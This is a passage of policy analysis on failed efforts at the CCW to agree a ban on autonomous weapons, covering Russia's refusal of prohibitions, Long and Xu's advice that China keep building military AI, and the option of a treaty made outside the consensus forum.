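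This outcome counts against Long and Xu's hope that a narrow ban would meet less resistance. The states at the conference had not tried their version, and Russia might have disliked it less than the proposals it saw. But before anyone had settled which weapons a ban would cover, Russia had already refused to promise prohibitions of any kind, so narrowing the ban would do little to persuade it.

The conference also left China in the situation for which Long and Xu had advised it to keep building military AI. By their reasoning, China was right to prepare, and so was every other state that did, which is one reason a treaty is now harder to get.

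Supporters of a treaty may now pursue one outside the CCW. Bode and colleagues (2023) had argued that differences between China, Russia and the United States made agreement difficult in a forum that works by consensus, and that progress would depend on a group of states leading a process outside it. States did this for landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. China joined neither treaty, so a treaty on autonomous weapons made this way might well not bind the country Long and Xu were advising.
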